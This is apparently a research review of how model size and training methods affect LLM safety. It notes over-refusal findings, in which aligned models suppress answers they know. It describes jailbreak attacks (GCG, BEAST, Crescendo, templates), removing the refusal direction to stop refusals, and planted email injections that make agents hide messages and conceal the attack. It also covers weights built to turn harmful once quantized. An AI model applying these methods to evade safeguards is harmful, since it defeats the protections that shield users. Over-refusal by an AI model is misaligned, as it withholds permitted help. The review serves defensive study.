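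A badly chosen dataset can lower accuracy far more. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for s1.1-7B, a reasoning model whose average accuracy before safety training was 57.8%. Accuracy fell to 40.7% after training on the STAR-1 dataset, to 21.1% after R1-ACT and to 18.5% after DirectRefusal. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that a larger model, s1.1-32B, can also lose a lot: its average accuracy fell by 30.91% after training on DirectRefusal and by 7.09% after SafeChain. The 7B model lost more from DirectRefusal than the 32B model did, but the two papers may have used different tests. For both models, the choice of dataset changed the loss by more than 20 points.

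After training on the STAR-1 examples, s1.1-7B lost about 17 points, while the 7B model in Wang and colleagues' study lost only 3. Both models have 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap, though the sets of tests may differ. The gap may also arise because safety data do more damage when they differ more from what the model would write itself. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B had an accuracy of 18.5%, compared with 48.7% when the data were first refined to be closer to the model's own output. Safety was comparable or better with the refined data.

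Safety training can also make a model less useful by causing it to refuse too often. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) measured how often aligned models decline sensitive questions about culture. Across 17 models of known size, the refusal rate had a rank correlation of only 0.169 with size. A correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about half the time, though a sample of 17 could miss a modest effect. The models were no less accurate after alignment on the questions they did answer, so the training had suppressed answers without erasing the underlying knowledge.

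### Storage

Capacity can mean storage for what safety training teaches, the ability to serve conflicting objectives with one set of weights, or the ability to recognise an attack unlike anything in the training data. A model may be short of one of these but not the others.

Storage is the easiest to estimate. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li estimated that a language model can hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model with 3 billion parameters could then hold

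$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} \approx 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

The STAR-1 examples would take up very little of the model's storage. Wang and colleagues limited each of the 1,000 examples to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 8.2 million. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits, so a model that memorised every example word for word would need at most about 140 million bits, or 2.3% of its storage. The space used should be far lower, because text is predictable and the model only needs to learn the pattern. A large laboratory's safety data may be many times bigger, but its models don't need to memorise the wording either. This estimate is for facts, though, and a habit of refusing may not take up space in the same way.

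Research on how models refuse also suggests that storage isn't the problem. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a vector of numbers, called activations. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024, in open chat models from small to large, that refusal depends on a single direction in these activations. To find such a direction, researchers average the activations for prompts that the model should refuse, then subtract the average for harmless prompts. If $r$ is the result, scaled to length 1, they can remove it from an activation $x$ or add more of it:

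$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x + \alpha r$$

Removing the refusal direction makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding enough of it makes the model refuse harmless ones. A vector of a few thousand numbers is enough to change refusal this way in a network with billions of parameters.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) consider this account incomplete in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. In models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hateful content, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any one of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the direction for harmful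 content suppressed that kind of refusal, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in categories such as incomplete questions.

Even several directions take up very little space. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) concludes that alignment appears to occupy a small part of a model's parameter space. But the refusal direction only encodes the decision whether to refuse. Detecting that a request is harmful comes first, and may take much more of the network. Compact storage may also make safety training easy to damage. The same paper notes that fine-tuning on mathematics problems can break a model's guardrails, so a company that adapts a small model to its own work could weaken them unintentionally.

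### Conflicting objectives

A model that learns to be both helpful and harmless gets some conflicting lessons, because the most helpful answer to someone planning a bank robbery is also a harmful one. Bai and colleagues saw this conflict in their preference models, which is their name for reward models. Those that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness judged harmlessness much worse than chance. To train on both, Bai and colleagues added the two losses:

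$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10, which makes harmlessness count ten times as much, lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. Larger preference models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. These results are direct evidence that small models have more trouble with conflicting objectives. However, a 3-billion-parameter model is more than 200 times the size of the 13-million-parameter one, and the models in this experiment only graded answers.

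In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) trained seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, to give fewer false answers and, in separate runs, to choose fewer answers that favour goals such as gaining power or wealth. The training adjusted only a small set of weights added to each model. Canale counted how many examples a model needed to reach a fixed target while staying within 2 points of its original MMLU score.

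The 0.5B model lost general ability as it trained, and met the target in only one of its six runs. In a second family, Qwen3, the 0.6B model never met either target. Larger models generally managed it. To describe the effect of size, Canale fits the compute that a correction needs to a power law,

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. For the answers about power and wealth, $\alpha$ was 0.71 among models with 3 billion parameters or more. Because the compute for one example grows in proportion to $N$, the number of examples changes as $N^{\alpha-1}$, or $N^{-0.29}$. A 3B model has one twenty-fourth as many parameters as a 72B one, so it would need $24^{0.29}$, or about 2.5, times as many examples. It would still use only about a tenth of the compute. Most developers who can train a model at all can afford that.

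Canale's tests also show that a worse fault isn't always harder to correct. Before training, the share of answers that agreed with the user's stated opinion rose with model size from 61% to 96%, but the number of examples needed to correct this stayed roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters.

The study is a preprint by one independent researcher. It used two-choice questions rather than free conversation, and the fit for models above 3 billion parameters was exploratory. Its results are still consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that it is hard to train very small models to behave safely without weakening their other abilities. The difficulty looks modest for models with several billion parameters.

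### Recognising unfamiliar attacks

Size has a clearer effect on a model's ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful prompts by measuring how far a prompt's activations lay from those of ordinary helpful requests. Their score is the probability that a random harmful prompt is rated more unusual than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Without harmful examples to learn from, the detector worked better on larger models and reached about 0.85 on the 52B model. With ten harmful examples, it reached 0.94 on the 52B model and 0.86 on the 13M model.

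The larger model still did better when both had the same ten examples, which supports the capacity explanation. But those examples brought the smallest model to the level that a model 4,000 times its size had reached without any, so relevant data can apparently make up for a good deal of missing skill.

Of the three kinds of capacity, this skill is the most plausible weakness in a model with a few billion parameters. How much it matters for injection is unclear, because the invoice example's instruction to forward an email resembles an ordinary request, and a detector for strange prompts might miss it.

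### Averaging weights from before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) show in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* that a simple change in method can improve a model's alignment and its general ability at once, so the alignment tax does not come entirely from a lack of capacity. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on example conversations to get the weights $\theta_0$. They then applied a form of RLHF, using the data from Bai and colleagues, to get the weights $\theta$. In this form, the model generates several answers to each prompt and is trained on the one that the reward model scores highest.

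As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common-sense scores improved at first and then fell. Lin and colleagues then averaged the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a weight that RLHF moved from 0.8 to 1.2 becomes 1.0. Averaging requires no further training, so a developer can try several values of $\alpha$ and keep the one with the best balance of reward and ability.

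Averaging the whole model still gives up some reward to recover ability, but it offered a better trade-off than nearly every other method Lin and colleagues tried, including stopping RLHF early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. Mixing in pretraining text, up to four times as much as the RLHF data, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. They suggest that the sample was too small, at only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

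Averaging only the lower layers raised both the reward and the test scores. The averaged model has as many parameters as the one RLHF produced, so a 3B model could do better on both without being larger. Part of its alignment tax was therefore forgetting that a better method could avoid. Lin and colleagues then gave different groups of layers their own values of $\alpha$ and tested this version on Mistral-7B as well. They did not test a very large model, so their results don't show whether small models benefit more than large ones.

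Developers can also add alignment data during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that including synthetic alignment data in the pretraining mix had only a marginal effect on general ability. Only whoever pretrains the model can do this, whereas anyone with both sets of weights can average them.

### Distilling safety reasoning

Weight averaging recovers lost ability, but it doesn't teach a small model to recognise new attacks. Deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it decides whether to answer. Shi and colleagues argue that a small model may have difficulty learning this reasoning, and that a model trained this way is slow on a phone because it reasons about nearly every request. EASE, which they published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, addresses these problems in two phases.

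The first phase teaches the small model to reason about safety by imitating a larger one, called the teacher:

1. A language model sorts 10,000 harmful requests into categories, each of which has a written safety policy.
2. The teacher receives a request, its category and the policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
3. Llama Guard 3, a classifier model, checks the answers, and Shi and colleagues discard the harmful ones.
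4. The small model trains on the request, the reasoning and the answer. It never sees the policy, so it has to learn to apply the rules without having them in its prompt.

Shi and colleagues compared teacher models for Qwen2.5 1.5B on 250 jailbreak prompts. Reasoning models were better teachers than ordinary language models, and smaller reasoning models were better than larger ones, but a 7B teacher was too weak and sometimes gave harmful answers itself. They chose a 14B Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They believe a small model can't follow the reasoning of a much stronger teacher. This is some of the best evidence that capacity limits what safety training can teach a small model, though it comes from one student model and a short test.

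The second phase teaches the small model to reason when a request resembles a jailbreak that worked on the original model, and to answer directly otherwise. To find those jailbreaks, Shi and colleagues gave the original model 10,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public jailbreak dataset. The teacher then wrote reasoning for 1,500 of the requests that succeeded. The training data also included 1,000 plainly worded harmful requests with short refusals and 1,750 ordinary tasks with direct answers.

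Shi and colleagues compared EASE with ordinary refusal training and with deliberative alignment. The table shows how often jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak test set succeeded.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Deliberative alignment | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

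EASE also lowered the success rate of PAIR, an automated jailbreak attack, from 36–42% to at most 2%. It reduced average scores on the three general tests by 0.3 points for each Qwen model and 0.7 for Llama, compared with 1.1 to 3.0 points for refusal training. Since EASE made these models safer with a smaller loss in general performance, refusal training can't have used up all their capacity for safety.

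EASE adds far less delay than deliberative alignment. On HellaSwag, Qwen2.5 1.5B originally wrote an average of 29 tokens per question, compared with 317 after deliberative alignment and 31 after EASE. A phone that generates 20 tokens a second would take about 16 seconds to answer with deliberative alignment and under 2 with EASE. Models trained with EASE reasoned about none of the general tasks, at most 4.5% of the plainly worded harmful requests, and about 80% of the WildJailbreak prompts.

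The jailbreak results may somewhat overstate the models' resistance. The second phase takes its examples from WildJailbreak's training set, so the models were trained on attacks similar to those in the test. On a separate collection of real jailbreaks, deliberative alignment did slightly better than EASE for the 1.5B model, with an attack success rate of 2.2% compared with 3.5%. Llama Guard also both filtered the training data and scored the tests, so harmful answers of a kind it failed to detect could have been missed at both stages.

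Learning from a larger model doesn't by itself make a small model safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which covers 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, warns that distillation and other post-training may systematically weaken safety. One example is the version of Llama 3 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. In EASE, by contrast, the teacher writes specifically about safety, and a classifier removes the teacher's failures.

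EASE's tests cover only jailbreaks, so they provide no evidence of protection against injection. The protection may not transfer, because a model trained with EASE learns to skip safety reasoning for ordinary tasks, and summarising today's mail is an ordinary task. If the model did reason about the invoice, it might object to sending a bank's message to a stranger, because the safety categories in the STAR-1 data include privacy. It would have no such reason to reject a planted instruction to recommend a product.

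Chen and colleagues' finding that ordinary alignment barely helps against injection supports the same conclusion. A developer could try adapting EASE by giving the teacher a policy about instructions in fetched text and collecting the injections that fool the small model. The small model would then need to start reasoning when it found an instruction in a document, even when the owner's request looked ordinary.

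## Red-teaming and adversarial training at different model sizes

Large laboratories repeatedly attack their models and retrain them on the attacks that worked. Developers of small models can do the same more cheaply, but small models should gain less from it if they lack the capacity for safety training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie et al., 2025) tested this on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters.

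The experiments used two model families. Pythia, built for research, comes in ten sizes all trained on the same text, so the models differ in little besides size. Qwen2.5 is more capable and was trained on far more text. Only the 14B Qwen is too large to count as a small model, so "larger" in the findings mostly means billions of parameters instead of millions.

Most of the experiments turn the models into classifiers, because a program can then check whether an attack worked. Howe and colleagues trained each model on up to six tasks:

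- deciding whether an email is spam
- deciding whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- finding the longer of two words

An attack adds a short string of tokens to the input and succeeds if it flips an answer the model previously got right. Excluding answers that were already wrong prevents a weak model from looking vulnerable just because it is bad at the task. In a seventh task, the chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests they should refuse.

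The password and word-length tasks most resemble prompt injection. Their prompts instruct the model to ignore everything after the second password or word, which is where the attack string goes. But the string is gibberish, while a real injection is usually a readable instruction.

The simplest attack tried up to 1,280 random strings per input. A stronger one, GCG, improves the string using the model's gradients, which indicate how each token affects the answer. It had 2 or 10 steps, depending on the task. A third attack, BEAST, builds its string one token at a time.

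Without safety training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against the 6.7-billion-parameter model than against one with 124 million, and size made no difference on word length. The Qwen2.5 classifiers were similarly inconsistent. Resistance rose steadily with size only when the Qwen chat models had to refuse harmful requests, and those were the only models in the study that had already gone through safety training. Howe and colleagues think larger models benefited more from that training.

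### Adversarial training

Howe and colleagues ran adversarial training in rounds. In each round, they attacked the current version of a classifier, added 200 attacked inputs to a pool, and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some clean. As the classifier improved, they increased the GCG attack from 8 steps to 64 because the weaker version had stopped working.

On several tasks, attack success fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so these classifiers showed little or no alignment tax.

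Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute overall, because each round takes more compute on a larger model. To use similar amounts of compute on each size, Howe and colleagues trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60. Models that started out more robust stayed more robust, but the gap did not widen.

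These results support only a weak version of the capacity explanation. A small model learns less from each attack, but its developer can afford many more rounds. This works better when a program generates the attacks than when people write them, as OpenAI's paid testers did, because 60 rounds of human attacks would be expensive for a model of any size.

Size mattered more when the test attacks differed from the training attacks. Training on GCG attacks protected models of every size from BEAST, a weaker attack. Howe and colleagues then moved the attack string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through. On the spam task, the larger Pythia models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected.

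A real attacker can put the planted line anywhere in the invoice. Varying its position in the training data, as Meta-SecAlign does, is an easy fix, and the results on spam suggest that small models need it more than large ones.

### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also measured how much compute an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate as the defender does more adversarial training. If $D$ is the defender's compute and $A$ is the attacker's, the measurements fall roughly on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

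$$\log A = s\log D + c \qquad\text{or}\qquad A = kD^{s}$$

Here $s$ is the slope of the line, and $c$ and $k$ are constants that set its height. If the slope is 1, doubling the defender's compute doubles the compute needed for the attack. The slope was below 1 in every model tested.

With a hypothetical slope of 0.6, an attacker needs $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5, times as much compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time when the defender doubles its compute. If the attacker also doubles its compute, it has about a third more than it needs, and its success rate rises above 2%. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times its original compute, but the attacker needs only $2^{6}$, or 64, times its own to maintain the 2% rate.

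The slope describes only growth, so which side uses more compute in total also depends on $k$. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking large enough models could take more compute than defending them. That is an extrapolation, because no model in this comparison had more than 12 billion parameters. The attacker's compute is also measured for a single input, while the defender trains once to protect every input. The compute needed per input might matter to someone attacking thousands of different assistants, but not to an attacker who needs only one forwarded email.

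### Attack cost by training stage and size

Classifiers don't write answers, so tests on them can't show how adversarial pressure affects a chat model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the compute needed to jailbreak chat models with three kinds of attack. One uses gradients, as GCG does. Another has a language model rewrite the request after each failure. The third, which uses the least compute, puts the request into ready-made templates. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench on which each attack succeeded.

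| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, pretrained only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |

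Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. All four copies have the same number of parameters, but the safest came from the middle of training. The later stages undid part of the protection, and attack templates worked almost twice as often on the final model as on the fine-tuned one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks, and that the last stage, which rewards answers only as right or wrong, may have made careful refusals a lower priority.

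Among the Qwen models, size helped mainly against the gradient attack. The compute needed to succeed on half the requests rose from 20 trillion operations for the 0.5B model to 400 trillion for the 7B model. Most of that twentyfold increase comes from the extra compute needed to run a larger model. Processing $L$ tokens with a model of $N$ parameters takes about $2NL$ operations, so each step against the 7B model takes about 15 times as many operations as one against the 0.5B model. With templates, the compute rose only from 8 to 23 trillion operations, and the attack still succeeded on 94% of requests. The larger size would therefore give little protection against an attacker who chose the method requiring the least compute.

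Safety training can also make a model more resistant to some attacks but less resistant to others. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had further reinforcement learning for safety. The rewriting attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, and the template attack's rate barely changed, from 86% to 83%, but the gradient attack's rate rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training had used attacks in ordinary language, whereas the gradient attack produces strings that look nothing like it. A developer who tested only with readable attacks would have missed the increase.

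### Two surveys of small models

Wang, He and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025), a different group from the one behind STAR-1, ran the largest comparison of small models under attack. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, they tested 59 chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. They asked each model 70 harmful questions in 14 categories, first directly and then through 11 kinds of jailbreak. A classifier model judged the answers.

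The average success rate across all 12 methods was above 40% for 36 of the 59 models, and 22 of them answered more than half of the questions when asked directly. The table shows a few of the small models and the two larger ones that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison.

| Model | Direct questions | Average over all 12 methods |
|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B Chat | 75.7% | 68.0% |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | 18.6% | 51.4% |
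| Qwen2 0.5B | 10.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.0% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.1% | 39.3% |
| Phi-3 mini (3.8B) | 14.3% | 33.0% |

The strongest evidence that larger models are safer comes from StableLM. The 1.6B model answered harmful questions asked directly four times as often as the 12B model, and Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family tend to learn safety rules more effectively. However, most of the gap disappears under jailbreaks. Two attacks that use long templates succeeded more often against the 12B model (86% and 94%) than against the 1.6B model (66% and 80%). In the Qwen3 family, the 14B model was no safer on average than the 4B model.

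Comparisons between families suggest that the training recipe matters more than model size. Qwen2 0.5B answered about half as many direct questions as StableLM 12B, which has 24 times as many parameters. Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 were among the strongest small families, and all of their models in the table had lower averages than either of the larger models.

In their smaller survey, Yi and colleagues also found Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 strong against direct questions, but they reported much lower success rates, such as 2.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 21.4% in the larger survey. The two groups used different judges and questions, and Wang and colleagues included requests for legal opinions and financial advice, which a model can often answer harmlessly. A model's rank within one survey is therefore more informative than its percentage.

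Yi and colleagues found that a model could resist one attack and fail badly against another. GCG succeeded against the 4-billion-parameter MiniCPM3 only 2% of the time, but an attack that hides the request inside a layered story succeeded 62% of the time. They suspect that some developers trained their models against particular attacks. Red-teaming with a single method could miss such a weakness.

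### Models that fail plain requests

Some small models answer harmful requests more often when asked directly than when attacked with an elaborate jailbreak. In Wang and colleagues' survey, MobiLlama 1B answered 64.3% of direct harmful questions but 8.6% under Crescendo, an attack that starts with a harmless conversation and gradually moves towards the harmful request. To find out why, Wang and colleagues had another model rate how relevant the answers were. The model families that best resisted elaborate attacks gave the least relevant answers, and the relevance of their answers dropped the most between direct questions and jailbreaks. These models had lost track of the request, much as TinyLlama did when it could not decode ArtPrompt.

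Such models are also less useful to an attacker when a jailbreak works. The successful answers often repeated the same phrases, and the classifier counted them as harmful even when they contained little practical detail. For the Dolly family, the repetition rate was 80%.

A red team that used only its most sophisticated attacks would rate MobiLlama as fairly safe. The team would also recommend the wrong remedy, because the model needs ordinary training in refusing plain requests before it needs adversarial training. If the developer later improved the model's ability to follow long conversations but not its refusals, attacks like Crescendo could start to work.

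### Training recipe and size

Across the 59 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between size and average attack success. The rank correlation was 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. Model families differ in many other ways, which could hide a real effect of size, but several comparisons between models of the same size also suggest that training affects attack success.

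MiniCPM 2B answered 18.6% of direct questions after supervised fine-tuning and 45.7% after an additional round of direct preference optimization (DPO). H2O-Danube, another small family, also tended to get worse after DPO. The models with DPO often began by refusing and then complied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded general helpfulness and contained too few refusals. This matches the decline in Tulu 3, but DPO can also improve security. SecAlign uses the same loss with different preference pairs and makes the model more resistant to injection.

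A 1.5B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 27.1% of direct questions, and the average attack success rate across all 12 methods was 28.9%. Wang and colleagues also tested two distilled 1.5B models whose training had included reasoning about safety. The average was 6.7% for the model trained on the STAR-1 examples and 1.6% for RealSafe-R1. Wang's group did not make STAR-1 and tested attacks that its examples were not designed for, so these results are good evidence that a 1.5B model can learn much stronger resistance.

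Wang and colleagues also adversarially trained three of the most vulnerable chat models, with 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters. They used R2D2, a method that keeps a pool of jailbreaks and updates it as the model learns. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58% to 10%. The attack they had trained against stopped working, and several similar ones nearly did. Two attacks that reword requests in natural language still succeeded about 20% of the time, and Crescendo worked almost as well as before.

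The models learned from red-teaming, but mainly about attacks that resembled the training examples. It's hard to tell how much of that narrowness comes from their size. Howe and colleagues found that larger classifiers coped better when the position of an attack string changed, which suggests that size plays some part. But Wang and colleagues trained against only one kind of attack and did not train a large model the same way. Training against several kinds of attack would be the obvious next test.

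### Quantization after red-teaming

The model that a developer attacks and retrains may not be the one that people use. Developers usually train at 16 bits per weight. Someone, often an outside volunteer, then quantizes the released model so that it fits on a phone or laptop. In the simplest form of quantization, each weight $w$ moves to the nearest multiple of a step size $\Delta$:

$$\hat{w} = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

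Rounding to steps of 0.02, for example, changes a weight of 0.137 to 0.14. Four bits allow only 16 values for each group of weights, so almost every weight changes slightly. Common methods such as GPTQ and AWQ are designed to keep the model's calculations on sample text close to the original. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), that objective does not detect when safety behaviour gets worse, because a model can predict text as well as before and still refuse less often.

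*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) compares six models before and after several kinds of quantization, measuring the quality of their answers and how often they refuse harmful requests. Of 11 versions made with 4-bit GPTQ or AWQ, seven wrote answers at least as good as before, but their refusal rates fell by between 12 and 68 percentage points. Someone who checked only answer quality would have approved all seven.

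The jailbreak surveys found the opposite. Yi and colleagues saw no clear loss of safety in three quantized versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Wang and colleagues found that quantization made Qwen2.5 models slightly harder to jailbreak, with AWQ reducing attack success by 15.9%. They suggest that quantization filters out some of the noise that attacks exploit.

These results may be compatible, because quantization could make a model worse both at refusing and at following a complicated attack. The surveys tested elaborate jailbreaks on a single family, while the warning concerns plain harmful requests to models from four families. Earlier work is also mixed. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) cites one study that found no clear link between quantization and robustness and another in which quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better. *Preserving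 Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) cites a finding that behaviour varies more between quantization methods in smaller models. If that holds generally, small models need testing in the exact form in which they ship.

A single test may not show how quantization affects an agent. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models on tasks where a tool temporarily fails. With one prompt, the 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B outperformed the 4-bit version by 28.3 percentage points. When Hu rescored the same runs with stricter rules about output format, the 8-bit version did worse by 15 points. The tasks did not involve security, but an injection test on an agent also depends on prompts, tool calls and scoring rules, so its results could be just as unstable.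 The safety comparisons above cover refusals and jailbreaks, so they provide little evidence about whether quantization makes a model more likely to follow an instruction injected into a document such as an invoice.

Quantization can also hide deliberate tampering. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes attacks in which someone publishes a model that behaves well at full precision but becomes harmful once a user quantizes it. Red-teaming the published weights would not reveal the harmful behavior.

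One remedy is to repair the model after quantization, as *Q-resafe* (2025) does. This requires extra data, and *Safety-Preserving PTQ* argues that it also sacrifices some of the efficiency gained from quantization. That paper's method instead makes preserving safety one of the goals of quantization itself.

### A filter for quantized models

Another option is to leave the quantized model unchanged and screen the prompts before they reach it. In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) tested seven quantized models on phones, including versions of Gemma, Phi and Llama 3.2. Three of them (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5) gave unsafe responses to more than 80% of plainly worded harmful requests.

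It's unclear how much of this was due to quantization, because Nakka and colleagues compared the quantized models with and without their filter, not with the full-precision originals, which may have refused just as rarely. They also scored responses with an automatic refusal check from earlier work on GCG. This check may have counted irrelevant output as unsafe, the problem that led Yi and colleagues to drop keyword rules.

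The filter is a small classifier that reads the user's prompt and decides whether the model should answer it. It sorted 97.75% of prompts correctly on the dataset Nakka and colleagues built for it, and about 94% when running on phones. It removed at least 87% of unsafe responses on average, including every one caused by an attack that uses nested stories. The check took about 135 milliseconds, which a user would barely notice. Because the filter runs separately from the language model, it still works if that model is badly quantized or has been tampered with.

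For the email assistant, though, a filter like this checks the owner's request, while the attack is in the invoice. Filtering the invoice too might not help, since the filter was trained to recognise harmful questions rather than planted instructions.

### Attacks on released weights

Anyone can download an open model and attack it in private, where the developer sees none of the failed attempts. The GCG attack requires the model's gradients, which are available from a downloaded copy but not from a cloud service. In tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, a gradient attack on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or roughly one to three minutes per request. Wang and colleagues point out that misuse is also harder to trace on an offline model than on a cloud service, which can log every call.

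To prepare a prompt injection against a local assistant, an attacker needs to know or guess which model it uses. They can then download the same weights, test versions of the planted instruction until one works, and send a single email. For a cloud model, the attacker has to test against the service itself, where repeated failures may attract attention. The quantized version on the victim's laptop may behave a little differently from the attacker's copy, but popular quantized versions are usually public too.

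Attacks developed on one open model sometimes work on others. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised gradient attacks on an open model and used them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The paper names two different source models for this test, so it's unclear whether the source was much smaller than the target. Cloud models are therefore not entirely safe from attacks developed offline, but their developers can respond for all users at once.

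Fixing an open model takes longer. The developer has to retrain it and release new weights, which someone then has to quantize again. Quantization can lower refusal rates considerably, so the new quantized version needs its own safety tests. The app maker must then ship an update, and the user must install it.

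## Injection rates of small models and cloud models compared

Small models usually do worse than the best cloud models when researchers run the same injections against both, but some cloud models do as badly as small ones or worse. The size of the gap varies widely between tests, which use different attacks and different definitions of success.

### Cheap and flagship cloud models

The public contest that OpenClaw's guide cites covered 13 models, none of them small. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times.

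The contest had 41 scenarios in which an agent called tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email in the inbox, and wins if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

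In 32 of the scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final reply on up to three criteria, which always included whether the reply concealed the attack. Seven scenarios used only the check on the action, and two used only the check on the reply.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Anthropic's cheaper models did slightly worse than Opus, with a rate of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. Amazon's cheaper model, Nova 2 Lite, was more robust than the older Nova 1 Premier.

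The concealment rule seems to explain part of the difference between the Claude models, because Opus's replies gave the attack away more often than Haiku's. When Opus took the harmful action, it also passed the check on the reply 23.7% of the time, compared with 41.9% for Haiku. Dividing the final rates by these shares suggests that Opus took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and Haiku in about 3%, though this is a rough estimate because a few scenarios used only one check. By comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and passed that check in about 53% of those, which gives its final rate of 8.5%.

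Haiku also ran with thinking (written reasoning) enabled, while Opus and Sonnet ran without it. Dziemian and colleagues tested only Kimi K2, a large open model, both with and without thinking. When they reran attacks that had worked in the contest, 30% succeeded with it and 35% without it. If thinking helped Haiku too, the contest results understate the gap between Haiku and Opus. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had thinking enabled but still came last.

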